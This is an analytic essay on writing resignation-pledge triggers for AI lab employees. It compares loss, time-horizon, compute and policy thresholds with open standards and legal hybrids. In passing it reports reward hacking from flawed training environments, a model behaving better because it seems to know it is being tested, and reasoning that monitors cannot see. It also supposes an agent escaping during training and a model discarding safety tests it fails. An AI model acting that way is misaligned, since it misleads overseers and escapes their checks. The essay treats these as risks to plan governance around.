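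Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct continuations a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A milder change can also evade a limit. Suppose a limit forbids losses below 0.75 and a lab's model has a loss of 0.73 per character. If one character in a thousand is a Z, and the lab makes the model treat each Z as e^30 (about ten trillion) times less likely, the average loss rises by 30/1,000 = 0.03 to 0.76, which the limit permits. An auditor would catch this trick quickly, but might not recognize an odd choice about the last week of training as evasion.

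A limit on pretraining could also push labs toward smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considered riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one can teach a model to chase scores. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

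Kaplan also compared four recent Claude models in an automated audit of misaligned behavior, where a lower score is better. Scores improved with the strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treated this as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. He also conceded OpenAI's opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

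Kaplan's case against using loss alone as a trigger seems strong. The table alone shows that loss can be a very inaccurate indicator of danger, even when no one is trying to evade a limit. The claim that a cap would make AI less safe is less certain, since it is based on four models from one company.

A pledge across several labs would face a more basic problem, because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. A shared trigger of "trains a model with a loss below 0.75" would have fired at Anthropic more than three years ago, for a model that nobody now considers dangerous, and might only recently have fired at OpenAI. Labs could fix this by testing on the same text. Ivanov adjusted for the different ways models divide up text and found that using web pages, code or other material made little difference.

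Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Each addition covers something loss does not measure, but drafters would have to define a separate threshold and testing conditions for each.

### Lists of warning signs that cover too much

Drafters who worry about gaps can overcorrect. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Critics think the list covers systems already on the market. In November 2026, the magazine Reason published an article making this complaint, headlined *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

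The bill's sponsors understandably list precursors, since a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But the abilities that precede a dangerous system are often useful in harmless ones. Suppose a pledge required employees to resign if their lab "builds a model that can tell when it is being tested" or "uses AI to develop its next model". Either might be an early sign that a lab is losing control. But current models already show some awareness of being tested, and labs already use AI to help build their successors, so signatories would have to resign the day they signed.

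Narrowing the wording can bring back the original gap. If the trigger is "lets AI develop its next model without human involvement", a lab can avoid it by having one employee approve every change without reading it. Drafters could instead base the trigger on the percentage of the work done by AI, and Anthropic has begun to publish a measure of how much of its AI research AI performs. They would then need to decide what percentage is dangerous and how to count tasks that a person and a model did together.

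Longer lists also give a trigger more chances to fire by mistake. If a pledge names ten traits, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Congress can amend a bill before it passes, and prosecutors can decline to bring a case, but signatories who decline to act on their own trigger show the lab that they may do so again.

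### Evasion that everyone can see

Defenders of rules can accept all of this and still prefer them, because people can often see when someone is evading a clear line. Suppose a lab releases three models in a row that score 79.6, 79.2 and 79.8 percent on test Y, just below the limit of 80. If scores were otherwise equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 80, the chance of three in a row landing between 79 and 80 would be (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000. Most signatories would conclude, even without the arithmetic, that the lab was deliberately staying just under the limit. "Deploys recklessly" sets no threshold, so a lab that was testing how much its staff would tolerate would leave no such pattern.

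Evading the line may also require help from employees who signed the pledge. To hold a model at 79 percent, a manager may have to ask engineers to adjust its training or to test a version that scores low enough. These engineers would know that the company was cheating because it took the line seriously.

Seeing an evasion doesn't oblige anyone to resign, since the trigger condition has not been met. A clause against evasion could change that, but it would need some open wording. An evasion can still give people who disagreed about the danger a shared grievance, which could lead them to speak out or sign a stricter pledge. The Soviet blockade of Berlin stopped short of an attack, but it helped persuade Western governments to found NATO before it ended. Those governments had other reasons to form an alliance, and they had not just been asked to give up their jobs, so the example is only modest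 encouragement for signatories.

The defense works best when the evasion leaves public evidence. Three scores just under 80 are easy to notice if an outside evaluator publishes them. But most of a lab's staff may see no evidence when the lab quietly raises its own loss figure, measured on its own data.

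## How quickly do precise triggers go out of date?

A precise trigger can also fail without any evasion, because AI changes faster than people redraft pledges. Ordinary models can pass a numerical threshold sooner than the drafters expected and set off the trigger. The test behind the threshold can stop distinguishing dangerous models from harmless ones. A lab can also change its policies, so that the trigger's terms no longer refer to anything.

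### Models pass the number early

Drafters could easily have chosen METR's time horizon as a trigger. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes and that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

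Suppose employees had written a pledge that month with the trigger "The company releases a model with a time horizon of 24 hours or more." That is three working days for a skilled person, and it would have seemed a long way off. Starting from about one hour, models needed log₂(24) ≈ 4.6 doublings to get there. The date depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Months to reach 24 hours | Trigger fires around |
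| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 32 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | 18 | September 2026 |
| 3.6 months | 16.5 | July 2026 |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the last figure for METR in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Drafters who relied on the seven-month trend would have expected the trigger to fire 16 months later than the faster trend implies. They had some warning, because METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024.

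Forecasters who knew the data well also struggled. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 14 forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, and in early March Cotra raised the December forecast to more than 100 hours. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, much closer to Cotra's original forecast. But METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so it's hard to know which forecast was better.

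Drafters could allow for fast progress by setting the threshold higher. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a threshold must be about 100 times the current level to last two years. With a current level of 27 hours, that is about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. But if the doubling time went back to seven months, models would take almost four years to reach the same threshold. Drafters therefore can't know when models will reach the level they choose, or what else labs will be doing by then.

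### The test stops measuring

The dates in the table come from two different sets of tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so they were of little use for measuring a model that might manage 24-hour tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set, which lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modeling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 percent.

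By May the larger set was also too easy. Since then, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On the faster trend, models were due to reach the 24-hour trigger in July, when METR could not reliably tell whether one had. Even in February, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

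The November update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the 27-hour result is not on the same scale as the 50 minutes from March 2025. A signatory who didn't want to resign could fairly say that the pledge referred to the old tasks, for which nobody has a reliable measurement. A colleague could reply that the pledge mentioned only a time horizon, and that METR has now published one above 24 hours.

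The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If an error of that size affected the 27-hour figure, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. This matters more for a pledge with a 24-hour trigger, which depends on the horizon itself, than for forecasts of AI progress, which depend on the trend.

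METR also doesn't measure every model. In May its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A lab could release a model above the threshold without the lab or its staff ever finding out.

Using longer tasks may not fix the measure either. Cotra points out that a project lasting months is mostly a collection of smaller jobs, whereas a one-hour debugging job can't usefully be split among several people. A model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore make progress on projects of almost any size, in which case a threshold of 2,700 hours would not mark a real change in its abilities.

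Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, when the best score on the full set was 8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. A trigger set at 50 percent in early 2025 would have seemed to describe a distant, alarming system, but it would now cover a product on general sale. Raising the trigger to 90 percent would help only for a while, because no model can score above 100. The exam also has a refined version with 1,000 questions, so a pledge that didn't specify the version or whether tools count would leave signatories with several scores to choose from.

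### Passing an easy test proves little

Tests for biological weapons skills show another way a measure can stop working. According to a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer on safety commitments, the ideal experiment would ask determined amateurs to try to make a weapon with a model's help. Evaluators can't run that experiment, so they mostly use quick tests that are easier than the real task. If a model can't answer questions about virology, it probably can't guide someone through making a virus.

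A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, so the test loses most of its value once all models pass it.

Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick biology tests. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

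A rule based on "test Y", the virology exam, would probably go out of date in the same way. Drafters might pick 80 percent because no existing model came close. Two years later every new model might exceed it, including those with good safeguards, so the score would no longer help signatories decide which releases to worry about.

### Training compute

A threshold for computing power goes out of date because the amount of computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. This happens even though a count of operations doesn't depend on anyone's choice of questions.

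Anthropic's safety policy contains an example that shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose labs use three times as much training compute each year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective. A model with the abilities of today's 10²⁶-operation model would then need

after one year: 10²⁶ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations
after two years: 10²⁶ / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

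In the same example, effective compute grows ninefold a year (3 × 3). If the rate of progress doubled, it would grow 81-fold a year, and if training compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold. After one year, a model would then need only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations to match the abilities that had required 10²⁶, so a trigger set at 10²⁶ would miss it.

These numbers are illustrative, but recent evidence points the same way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

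A larger training run probably still produces a more capable model if the lab uses the same methods, and researchers need compute to test their ideas. But the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year, so a compute trigger becomes more under-inclusive over time unless somebody keeps lowering it.

### The words stop referring to anything

Employees could avoid choosing their own numbers for a pledge by borrowing from a lab's safety framework, the published policy that links model capabilities to required safeguards. Suppose Anthropic employees had promised in 2024 to resign if the company "releases an ASL-4 model without ASL-4 safeguards". AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, were Anthropic's series of increasingly strict requirements, and the company had left the fourth level largely undefined, planning to define it later.

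The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how that sentence would have gone out of date. In October 2024 the company decided that "ASL" would refer only to safeguards, not models, so no model could be classed as ASL-4. In February 2026 it stopped using the levels to set requirements for future models because it had found specific lists of controls "overly rigid". It now asks what sort of argument a developer should be able to make about safety. The pledge's trigger could no longer have been met, even though nobody had broken or repealed the pledge.

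A threshold can change while keeping its name. In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered AI that could significantly help produce weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. By July it covered AI that could substitute for scarce experts in developing weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic said it had revised the threshold to match the threat more closely, and the new wording may well be better. But if a pledge had simply referred to "Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons", the company would have changed the employees' red line without asking them.

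Drafters can keep a pledge's meaning fixed by citing a dated version of the lab's policy, but signatories might then have to apply a definition that the lab no longer tests for. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period.

### How Anthropic's research threshold changed

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has gone through nearly all of these changes. Such AI could lead to models improving faster than people can check them.

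Anthropic's 2023 policy set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. The company tested for these abilities with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024, it decided that the abilities, at the levels it had first considered, didn't call for stricter safeguards. It turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing and added a new threshold for AI research. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because its most accurate tests kept changing.

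The wording of the new threshold has changed several times since:

| Date | What would meet the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: AI that fully automates entry-level AI research work, and AI that dramatically speeds up effective scaling |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
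| April 2026 | The same idea, but explicitly about the progress of AI capabilities and not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects and that is plausibly due to automated research |

In early February 2026, Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). There, Anthropic introduced the comparison with 2018–2024 and acknowledged that it could not specify in much detail beforehand which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold.

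The rewrite also changed what Anthropic must do when it reaches a threshold. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new one separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reaching the research threshold commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. A staff pledge to resign if Anthropic "passes its research threshold without the required safeguards" would therefore have changed in meaning, because both the threshold and the requirements attached to it had changed.

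### Asking the staff

Anthropic's February risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR noted that the argument relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how employees used the models.

METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

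Surveying employees can still be informative after a test has saturated, because they know whether a model is doing work they used to do. In November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cited informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models were speeding them up about twelvefold. Cotra's own rough estimate, which started from METR's findings on the overall pace of progress, was about tenfold.

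A survey would make an awkward trigger for a pledge. If signatories had promised to resign once the average reported speedup passed some number, their own survey answers would help determine whether they had to leave. Those who wanted to stay would have a reason to report a smaller speedup.

### Almost exactly two

Applying the July wording took a great deal of judgment, even though its number makes it look more precise than the earlier versions.

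In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

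METR published its fuller assessment on the same day in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

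A threshold of two falls near the middle of that range, so anyone applying it has to decide which analysis to believe. They also have to decide whether the evidence fits Anthropic's wording, which refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities", because METR's estimate mainly concerns tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, similarly found acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. METR's November update gives a reason to assess work without clear answers separately. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

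Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders could not settle the matter by looking at the data. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included, and that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that the pace had not changed.

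People interpreted the same threshold differently that month. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10 Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

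Because the threshold used the word "expect", Anthropic could declare it met without waiting for proof, which is arguably cautious when proof might come too late. But this also made the decision depend on judgment. Anthropic began by giving models tasks of known length, and three years later it was deciding whether a forecast was good enough. In July, the company conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

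Employees with a pledge using the same words would have had to make that judgment themselves, mostly without the evidence. The trigger "Anthropic announces that it has met its threshold for automated research" would have been much easier to apply, and would have been met on November 10. But it would also have let the company decide when, or whether, its staff had to act.

### What an old trigger does to a pledge

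Suppose a pledge contains five triggers, one of which is the 24-hour time horizon. A lab releases a model that reaches 27 hours, customers use it to write software, and no serious harm follows. Few signatories would resign over that, and most would probably be right not to. But managers would have seen the staff ignore one trigger, and may doubt that they would act on the other four.

The damage depends on whether managers know that the trigger was out of date. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that the signatories are serious. Serious signatories would act on a valid trigger 80 percent of the time, and the others 5 percent of the time. If nobody acts, the chance that they are serious falls to

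(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent

If everyone knew that the trigger was obsolete, even serious signatories might act on it only 20 percent of the time. Inaction would then reveal much less, and the estimate would fall only to about 46 percent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that organizers should withdraw an old trigger before a model reaches it, since withdrawing it afterwards looks like an excuse.

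The harm from a trigger that can no longer fire is harder to notice. The pledge about ASL-4 models would still be on the website with several hundred signatures. Signatories might stay at the lab because they believed the trigger would fire when it was time to leave, and organizers would see no urgent reason to write another pledge. The lab could also truthfully say it had never crossed its employees' red line.

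Organizers can catch both problems by reviewing the text regularly, but frequent redrafting takes much of the effort that a rule is supposed to save. Expiry dates, or thresholds that move with the best existing models, might make this easier.

### Standards age too

Defenders of rules can reply that open wording also goes out of date, because people get used to risks. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after several flights, but the shuttle had come back safely each time, and they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

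The same thing could happen to "recklessly". An employee in 2023 might have called it reckless to let AI models speed up the development of their successors tenfold. By 2026 that employee would have watched the speedup grow with each new model, and might see the latest increase as routine. The pledge would contain the same word, but only a worse release would trigger it.

This kind of ageing is harder to notice. Anyone can see that 27 is more than 24, and the signatories can then argue about what to do. When people become more tolerant, they have no similar comparison to make, and the change is especially hard to see if they have all changed together.

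On the other hand, people sometimes have good reasons to worry less. Anthropic may have been right to decide in 2024 that its original threshold for self-copying models was too low. A standard lets signatories use what they have learned since signing, while a rule holds them to what the drafters believed at the time. But signatories who have come to worry less may find it hard to tell whether they have learned something or become complacent.

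Signatories who judged a set of hypothetical releases before signing could judge the same ones again each year. If 70 percent of them called a release reckless in the first year and only 40 percent did in the third, their standard would have loosened. They would still have to work out whether they had been too worried before or were too relaxed now.

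## How can precise and open wording be combined?

Drafters may want a hybrid trigger, which combines precise and open wording, because precise triggers go out of date and open ones leave signatories arguing. Courts have long used legal versions of such hybrids. Wilson (1995), in *Surveying the Forms of Doctrine on the Bright Line-Balancing Test Continuum*, describes American judges using exceptions, escape hatches and lists of factors, often several at once. Wilson thought the choice among them was mostly a question of technique, and that legal theorists had wrongly turned it into a dispute about ideology.

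In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein placed such forms of wording on a range from strict rules to unlimited discretion, with presumptions, factors and standards in between. Six hybrids could suit a pledge, ranging from a rule with an expiry date, which leaves signatories almost nothing to judge, to a standard with listed factors, which leaves nearly everything to their judgment.

### Joining with "and" or "or"

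Suppose a rule based on test scores flags 70 percent of dangerous releases and 4 percent of harmless ones, while signatories applying the standard "recklessly" would flag 80 percent of dangerous releases and 10 percent of harmless ones. If the rule and the signatories make their mistakes independently, a red line triggered by either one misses 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent of dangerous releases. A red line that requires both is triggered by 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4 percent of harmless releases.

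| Trigger | Fires on dangerous releases | Fires on harmless releases | Chance that a firing is justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule alone | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Standard alone | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| Rule or standard | 94% | 13.6% | 12% |
| Rule and standard | 56% | 0.4% | 74% |

These rates are invented, and real mistakes would overlap. If every release that broke the rule were also judged to break the standard, "or" would give the same results as the standard alone, and "and" the same results as the rule alone. But whatever the rates, "or" leads to fewer misses and more false alarms, and "and" does the reverse.

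People can resign only once, which is a reason to join the precise and open conditions in a pledge to resign with "and", so that both must be met. A few false alarms would not ruin a pledge to make a public statement, so "or" may suit that pledge better.

One reason to join a precise condition and an open one with "or" is that it makes the red line harder to evade. If the trigger requires both a score above 80 percent and recklessness, a lab can act recklessly without crossing the line by keeping the score at 79. If either condition is enough, the lab has to avoid both.

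### Rules that expire or move

Legislatures sometimes pass laws that expire on a set date unless renewed. The US ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994, ended ten years later because Congress did not extend it. A pledge could likewise have its 80 percent threshold expire after one year unless renewed. Signatories would need no more judgment than under an ordinary rule, and the organizers would have to revisit the number before it became badly outdated.

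A lab that wanted to cross the line could wait for the expiry date and hope the staff had not agreed on a new threshold. Renewal also gives people an easy moment to drop out. If 90 percent of signatories renew every six months, a group of 100 shrinks to 66 after two years and 59 after two and a half, at which point a pledge that needs 60 resignations could not succeed.

The organizers could update the number without collecting new signatures, but signatories would then be promising to resign over a threshold someone else will choose. The pledge also has to specify what happens if the organizers can't agree on a new number. Letting the trigger lapse is probably better than keeping the old number, since a lapse at least makes it clear that the trigger needs replacing.

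Drafters could instead tie the threshold to a changing baseline, as governments adjust tax brackets for inflation. The trigger might be "The company releases a model with a time horizon more than ten times that of the best model available a year earlier." This would not go out of date as a 24-hour threshold did, but it would measure how fast time horizons grow instead of whether they have reached a fixed level. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 3.3-fold in a year, which is well short of the trigger. If they double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold, and an ordinary release could meet it.

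A moving threshold, which compares a model with recent ones, detects acceleration. Models could reach any level of ability without crossing it if they improved steadily. A comparison with rival labs has a similar gap, because labs that advance together never pull far ahead of each other. A moving threshold might suit a red line about progress too fast for anyone to check. It is a poor fit for a red line about biological weapons, because that danger depends on what a model can do, regardless of what earlier models could do.

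### Presumptions that the lab can rebut

A rebuttable presumption treats the trigger as met once a precise condition holds, unless the lab shows otherwise. American merger law has worked this way since 1963, when the Supreme Court blocked a merger of two Philadelphia banks that together would have held at least 30 percent of the local market. Courts presume that a merger on that scale harms competition, and the merging companies must prove it won't.

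A pledge could include a presumption that any release scoring above 80 percent crosses the red line, and give the lab 14 days to respond. The lab that released its model only to forty vetted hospital laboratories could then publish its customer list and filters, and nobody would have to resign. A presumption can correct an over-inclusive rule, but it doesn't help when the rule is under-inclusive, as with the downloadable model that scored 77 percent and would never trigger it.

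Moving the burden of proof can change the result even if nobody's opinion changes. In the earlier example of 100 signatories, each had a 55 percent chance of deciding that the trigger had fired, and the chance that at least 60 would agree was 18 percent. Suppose the trigger is instead presumed to have fired unless at least 60 signatories accept the lab's rebuttal. If opinions are the same, each signatory has a 45 percent chance of accepting it, and the chance that at least 60 do is about 0.2 percent. The pledge would almost always give a clear answer, which is that the trigger has fired. However, the people who believed the lab might still refuse to leave, and if they all stayed, the remaining 55 or so would usually be too few.

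If the lab may offer any argument as a rebuttal, it will publish a long safety report, and signatories will have to decide whether the report is convincing. They would face nearly the same question if the red line used the word "recklessly". Drafters can avoid this by listing the permitted grounds for rebuttal, such as access limited to fewer than 100 vetted customers.

### Rules with an anti-avoidance clause

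If a lab deliberately holds a model's score at 79 percent, signatories can fairly count it as 80 only if they agreed in advance to a clause that covers evasion.

Tax law relies heavily on such clauses. In 1995 the US Treasury added one to its detailed partnership rules, telling officials and courts to apply those rules according to their purpose as well as their wording. In 2010 Congress put a related doctrine into statute. Where it applies, a transaction counts for tax purposes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Congress did not clearly say when the doctrine applies, so courts still have to decide.

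The tax scholar David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that an anti-abuse clause allows the rest of the law to be simpler. Legislators who rely on rules alone can't ignore rare transactions, because taxpayers will make a rare transaction common if a rule treats it too generously. They therefore end up writing provisions for thousands of oddities. With an anti-abuse clause, they can write rules for ordinary cases. Drafters of a pledge could similarly define "releases" and "scores" in a sentence each, without trying to foresee every test setting or combination of models that a lab might use to stay under the limit.

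Courts have not applied these clauses consistently. Choi (2019), in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, explains that judges have traditionally weighed several facts about the taxpayer's case without considering the statute the taxpayer was trying to get around. Some judges consider the statute anyway, so results vary. Choi proposes treating the doctrines as presumptions about how to read a statute. A pledge can reduce this inconsistency by stating the purpose of its threshold, so that signatories at least judge evasions against the same purpose.

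Drafters also have to choose between testing for motive and testing for effect. If a red line uses the words "takes steps to avoid the threshold," signatories have to judge what managers intended, and most could only guess. A tester could check the alternative wording, "or would have scored above 80 percent under the settings used for the company's previous model." This version misses some ways of evading the threshold, but several hundred people could apply it much more easily.

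Either version covers only conduct that keeps a lab outside the rule. If a lab lets a model run its own safety tests and discard the ones it fails, the people there may not have been thinking about test Y.

### Catalogs

A catalog can cover events of that kind. In *Catalogs*, Parchomovsky and Stein use the word for a list of specific items followed by a residual clause, such as "and the like", that extends the list to other things of the same kind. English courts were interpreting catalogs by 1596, and modern statutes contain many of them, but legal theorists have mostly written as if only rules and standards existed.

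One of their examples, based on a Michigan statute, is a ban on leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked vehicle. The ban probably covers a hamster, but it doesn't cover an alligator, even one its owner calls a pet, because the mention of dogs and cats limits "another pet" to animals people ordinarily keep at home. This residual clause is therefore much narrower than a standard. A judge can't add alligators because they suffer too, or excuse someone who left a dog in the car for a good reason.

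The other items in a list can also narrow a broad word. US bankruptcy law does not cancel debts that arise from fraud, embezzlement, larceny or "defalcation" by someone managing another person's money. On its own, "defalcation" could mean any failure to pay what one owes. In 2013 the Supreme Court limited the word to misconduct as blameworthy as the other items on the list.

Parchomovsky and Stein argue that catalogs are often better than both rules and standards, because they give people certainty about the listed conduct with less effort than a complete set of rules. Both advantages should carry over to a pledge. Signatories would have little to debate if the lab did something on the list, and the drafters would only have to describe the events they could describe well. Parchomovsky and Stein also value catalogs for keeping judges within limits set by the legislature, but that benefit has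 no real counterpart in a pledge.

The residual clause is harder to transfer to AI pledges. Judges can look at which animals millions of households keep as pets, but signatories have no similar practice to show them which AI incidents are alike. Suppose a pledge lists releasing a model that scores above 80 percent on test Y, letting the public download a model that scores above 60 percent, and selling either to a military, "or similar conduct". Every item involves giving a model to outsiders, so a signatory could fairly conclude that the pledge doesn't cover an agent escaping during training, even though the drafters would have been horrified by it.

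The lab could add that the drafters must have considered internal use and left it out. Drafters can prevent such arguments by choosing items that differ in every respect except the one they care about, or by naming the common feature in the residual clause. The wording "or other conduct that creates a similar risk of mass death" would cover the escaped agent if the risk was great enough. People could then dispute how large the risk was again, but only for events not on the list.

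### Standards that need objective evidence

Section 502 of the Taft-Hartley Act already allows some American workers to walk out over dangerous conditions without breaking a promise not to strike. Stopping work "in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions" does not count as a strike under the section, but the wording leaves unclear whether an honest fear of such conditions is enough.

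*Labor Law* (Geyelin, 1974) describes the Supreme Court case on this question. A ventilation structure collapsed at a Gateway Coal Company mine, reducing the airflow, and the company evacuated the miners. The company's records showed normal airflow for that period, apparently because three foremen had falsified them. The miners voted not to work unless the company suspended the foremen. The company agreed, but later reinstated two of them, and the miners walked out.

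A federal appeals court sided with the miners, reasoning that a good-faith fear of physical danger would satisfy section 502. In *Gateway Coal v. Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one and required a union relying on the section to have "ascertainable, objective evidence" for its conclusion that conditions were abnormally dangerous. Without such evidence, a court would have to conduct a "wholly speculative" inquiry into the workers' motives.

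Geyelin preferred the Supreme Court's version because courts could apply it more easily and unions would find it harder to abuse. But Geyelin doubted that section 502 covered the Gateway walkout anyway. It was unclear whether a careless foreman counts as a dangerous "condition", and miners on every shift had stopped work, including those who did not work under the two foremen.

The Court left "abnormally dangerous" as open as before and added a second requirement with "and". A pledge could do the same by requiring resignation if the company "recklessly deploys a model, as shown by objective evidence". Two signatories who disagreed about recklessness would at least have to point to evidence that both could examine.

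"Objective evidence" also turned out to need interpretation. The Sixth Circuit's *TNS, Inc. v. N.L.R.B* (2002) concerned a Tennessee factory that made armor-piercing projectiles from depleted uranium, a radioactive metal that can cause cancer when people inhale it over long periods. Workers walked out on May 1, 1981, complaining about uranium dust. The company hired permanent replacements and would not take the old workers back. The case then went back and forth for two decades:

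| Date | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| July 1987 | An administrative judge rules for the workers. |
| December 1992 | The National Labor Relations Board rules for the company, but no majority agrees on the reasons. |
| February 1995 | An appeals court tells the Board to settle on a legal test. |
| September 1999 | The Board adopts a test with four conditions and rules for the workers. |
| July 2002 | The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, cancels the Board's decision. |

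The union's complaint first said that the workers believed conditions were abnormally dangerous. The company asked for its dismissal because the statute refers to dangerous conditions, not to beliefs about them, and the union had to amend the complaint. Nineteen years later, the Sixth Circuit accepted the Board's view that a good-faith belief was enough if objective evidence supported it. Drafters of a pledge could avoid that dispute by saying whether the trigger is the danger itself or a reasonable belief in it.

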